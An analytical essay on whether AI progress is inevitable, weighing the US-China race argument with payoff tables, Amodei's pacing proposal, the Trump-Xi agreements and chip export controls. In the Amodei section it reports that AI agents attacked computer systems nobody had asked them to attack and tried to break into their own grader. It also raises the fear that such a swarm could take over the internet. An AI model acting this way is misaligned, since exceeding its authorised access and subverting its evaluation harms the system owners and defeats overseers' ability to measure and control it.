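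Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the proper test of restraint, because nothing else can do what they do, and take the arsenals that many countries built as proof that restraint fails. Governments did fail to prevent the invention, but they then had considerable success in limiting who possessed it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. Many others could have built them but didn't, because of treaties, inspections and alliances, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had.

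Like nuclear weapons, AI has military value and depends on something scarce, advanced chips in its case and enriched uranium in theirs. But people can copy a finished AI model, and almost every industry wants to buy one. None of these cases combines quick profits, military value and easy copying, so none shows that a worldwide halt to AI would work. They do show that a technology can be possible and useful without its spread being inevitable.

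Lawmakers can also forbid one use of a technology without stopping the rest. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Image generators had made nudification apps easy to build, and someone could have called the apps an unavoidable result of the technology, but the other uses of image generators do not depend on them. It is too early to tell how well the ban works, and a determined person may still be able to make such pictures with a model that runs on a home computer.

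Lawmakers added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Critics of inevitabilism can cite the ban as evidence that choice remains. People who doubt that governments will restrain AI can cite the postponement, but that was also a choice, since lawmakers could have kept the earlier dates.

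## The claim that a rival will build it if we do not

The race argument is that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would then take the lead. Two senior American politicians used it in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its competitive edge to China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a week earlier, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

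The argument behind these remarks is serious. Chinese companies already build models close to the best American ones. If American companies stopped, their Chinese rivals would probably carry on, and the systems that a pause was meant to prevent would arrive anyway, under a government that Americans can't vote out and that could use them in weapons and cyberattacks. Bessent also thinks that America's lead helps diplomacy. In May he said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, a unilateral American slowdown would weaken Beijing's incentive to make the agreement that supporters of a slowdown want.

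This claim is about what China would do if the United States alone held back. It can be true even if AI is not inevitable, because the two countries could hold back together. It also differs from companies' argument that they are replaceable. A company that makes that argument thinks holding back would change little, whereas Johnson and Bessent think that if the United States held back, it would change which country leads.

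The forecast leaves open how to treat the companies at home. Johnson and Bessent both want to stay ahead of China, but Johnson said the companies can regulate themselves, while Bessent said the companies should be accountable for what they create.

### Two games

A simple game shows when racing is the better choice. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race or to pace, which means deliberately slowing but not stopping the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each pair is the payoff to the United States ("ours"), and the second is the rival's.

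| United States | China | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Paces | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Races | Paces | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. By racing instead of pacing, the United States gets 4 instead of 3 if China paces, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced.

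The second game adds the risk that a country that wins by racing alone will lose control of what it builds, so racing alone is now worth only 3, while pacing together is worth 4. Each country now does best by pacing if its rival paces and racing if its rival races. Let *p* be the chance that China paces. On average, pacing is then worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Pacing is worth more when *p* is greater than one half.

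Talk of an unstoppable race can therefore be self-fulfilling in the second game. If American leaders think there is a 70 per cent chance that China will pace, pacing is worth 2.8 to them and racing 2.4. If a year of speeches about China's determination lowers their estimate to 30 per cent, pacing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.6, so they race. Chinese leaders hear the same speeches, conclude that the Americans will race, and race too. Each side then has evidence that its pessimism was right, although each would have paced if it had expected the other to.

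A promise to slow down is harder to believe than a threat to race. Even in the second game, a country that secretly meant to race would get 3 instead of 1 if its rival paced, so it has a reason to promise restraint falsely. To make its rival think restraint more likely, a country would need to do something it would not do if it meant to race, such as admitting inspectors.

In the first game, changing a country's beliefs about its rival would not stop it from racing, because racing has a higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to pace. Only enforcement or different payoffs would help. Suppose a treaty imposed a penalty of 2 on any country that raced. Racing alone would then be worth 2, less than the 3 from pacing together, and racing against a racing rival would be worth −1, less than the 0 from pacing. But the penalty works only if inspectors catch the violation. If they do so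 with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds the gain of 1 from racing only when *q* is more than one half.

Real governments can choose many speeds, and they may disagree about which game they are in. If Chinese leaders see little danger, they will race, as in the first game. The United States should then race too, even if its own leaders see the danger. People who want both countries to pace have to persuade both Beijing and Washington of the danger.

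### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, days after Bessent's warning, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development. In January he had dismissed any substantial slowdown as untenable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, he writes, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The attacks injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

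He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
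- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

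Amodei is still concerned about the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard reports that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, they could spend up to six months on extra safety work. Amodei accepts the forecast that a rival will build the technology, but he treats it as a limit on how far to slow down instead of a reason not to.

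That allowance may be small. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A gap in test scores doesn't convert directly into months of lead, but a narrow lead would explain why Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

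Two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, backed the call the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the head of Google DeepMind also agreed, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

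Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Qi's article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, did not believe them. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. That matches the first game. Ma thinks American firms are nervous because Chinese models have improved so fast. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. The article shows how the proposal can look from China, where readers learn that Americans want everyone to slow down and also want to restrict China's chips. As a state newspaper, Global Times is a poor guide to what Chinese officials say in private.

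Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei means what he says but doubts that the industry should set its own pace. Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit it. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent for his evaluators, have power because governments require banks to admit them. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He predicts that they would earn ordinary salaries, sit beside highly paid Anthropic staff and eventually apply for jobs there.

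Karpf's criticism of voluntary evaluators is persuasive, but Amodei does ask governments to make other companies admit evaluators. Karpf also writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. This is a better reply to the unconditional claim that AI's future is inevitable than to Johnson, who could agree that American law shapes American companies and still worry about Chinese ones.

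Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, addresses the race argument more directly. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which AI capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories. A Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure without the United States being able to detect the attack or recover from it would be a serious threat, whatever its place on a leaderboard. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers, which a better model doesn't supply by itself.

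Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei fears that advanced AI could escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If the winner can't control its own system, racing alone is worth less, and the situation moves towards the second game. Bauschard also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might attack Taiwan or American interests if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The United States could therefore provoke a conflict by building a lead large enough to feel safe, even though that lead was supposed to prevent one.

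### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump rejected the calls for an AI slowdown (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). He has also said that he does not want to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). During the visit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

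At their September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

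The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed the technology. The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He insisted that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

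The two governments can evidently agree on something while competing, and a working incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. But neither government has promised to slow AI development.

There is also no good public evidence that a leading American company has slowed down since Amodei's essay. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because a company can train a model for months before announcing it, and a late release may mean caution, technical trouble or a shortage of chips. The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise access for evaluators. Limits on speed belong to the second step, which needs other companies to take part. The American government could impose such limits, since by Parekh's account it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

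### Whether China's pace is fixed

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from China, where companies did not choose it. Chinese developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in overseas data centres. An American rule that took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, requires licences for much of this renting. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

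The same article reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for its next flagship model. One source blamed American safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. The new chip rule could delay the release until 2027.

This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that China will build the same systems at the same speed whatever Americans do. The sources are anonymous, Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, and time between releases is a crude measure of progress. Z.AI also partly got round its difficulties. In late November it released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size.

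Supporters of the race argument can use the same evidence. If chip controls slow China, the United States can keep its lead and win the race without Beijing's agreement. Anthropic has long argued for such controls, and its representative Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. The company has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors, but the reports about Moonshot and Z.AI support its claim. Under Amodei's plan, a larger lead would also give American companies more time to spend on safety.

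Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, complicates the race argument, however. To the extent that Chinese developers distill American models, their speed depends partly on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. Nobody has measured by how much, and Chinese companies could still catch up through their own research. A delay forced on China also doesn't show that its leaders would accept one voluntarily. They may be less willing to if they think a slowdown is meant to keep them in second place.

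### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about China's intentions. Xi publicly called for safeguards in September, but he gave up little by doing so, and safeguards need not slow development. The evidence that Beijing would never slow AI development is also weak, because Trump went into the September summit wanting to leave AI as it was. A specific American offer, with limits that applied equally to both countries, would be a better test of China's intentions than either leader's speeches have been.

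Each side would also need to know whether the other was keeping its word. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside them, but they couldn't tell from a count what the chips were training. Evaluators inside the companies could find out more, but China would have to let them into its laboratories, and the United States would have to trust what they reported. If cheating is easy to hide, a country that paces risks getting the payoff of 0 in either game.

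The argument also depends on how much of the danger the two countries share. A Chinese lead in drones would threaten the United States and benefit China. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and spread across the internet could harm both countries, whichever had built it. Amodei fears both outcomes, which is why he wants both to slow down and to stay ahead. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead makes most sense if the winner can control what it has built. The agents that attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack are evidence that developers can't yet rely on having that control.
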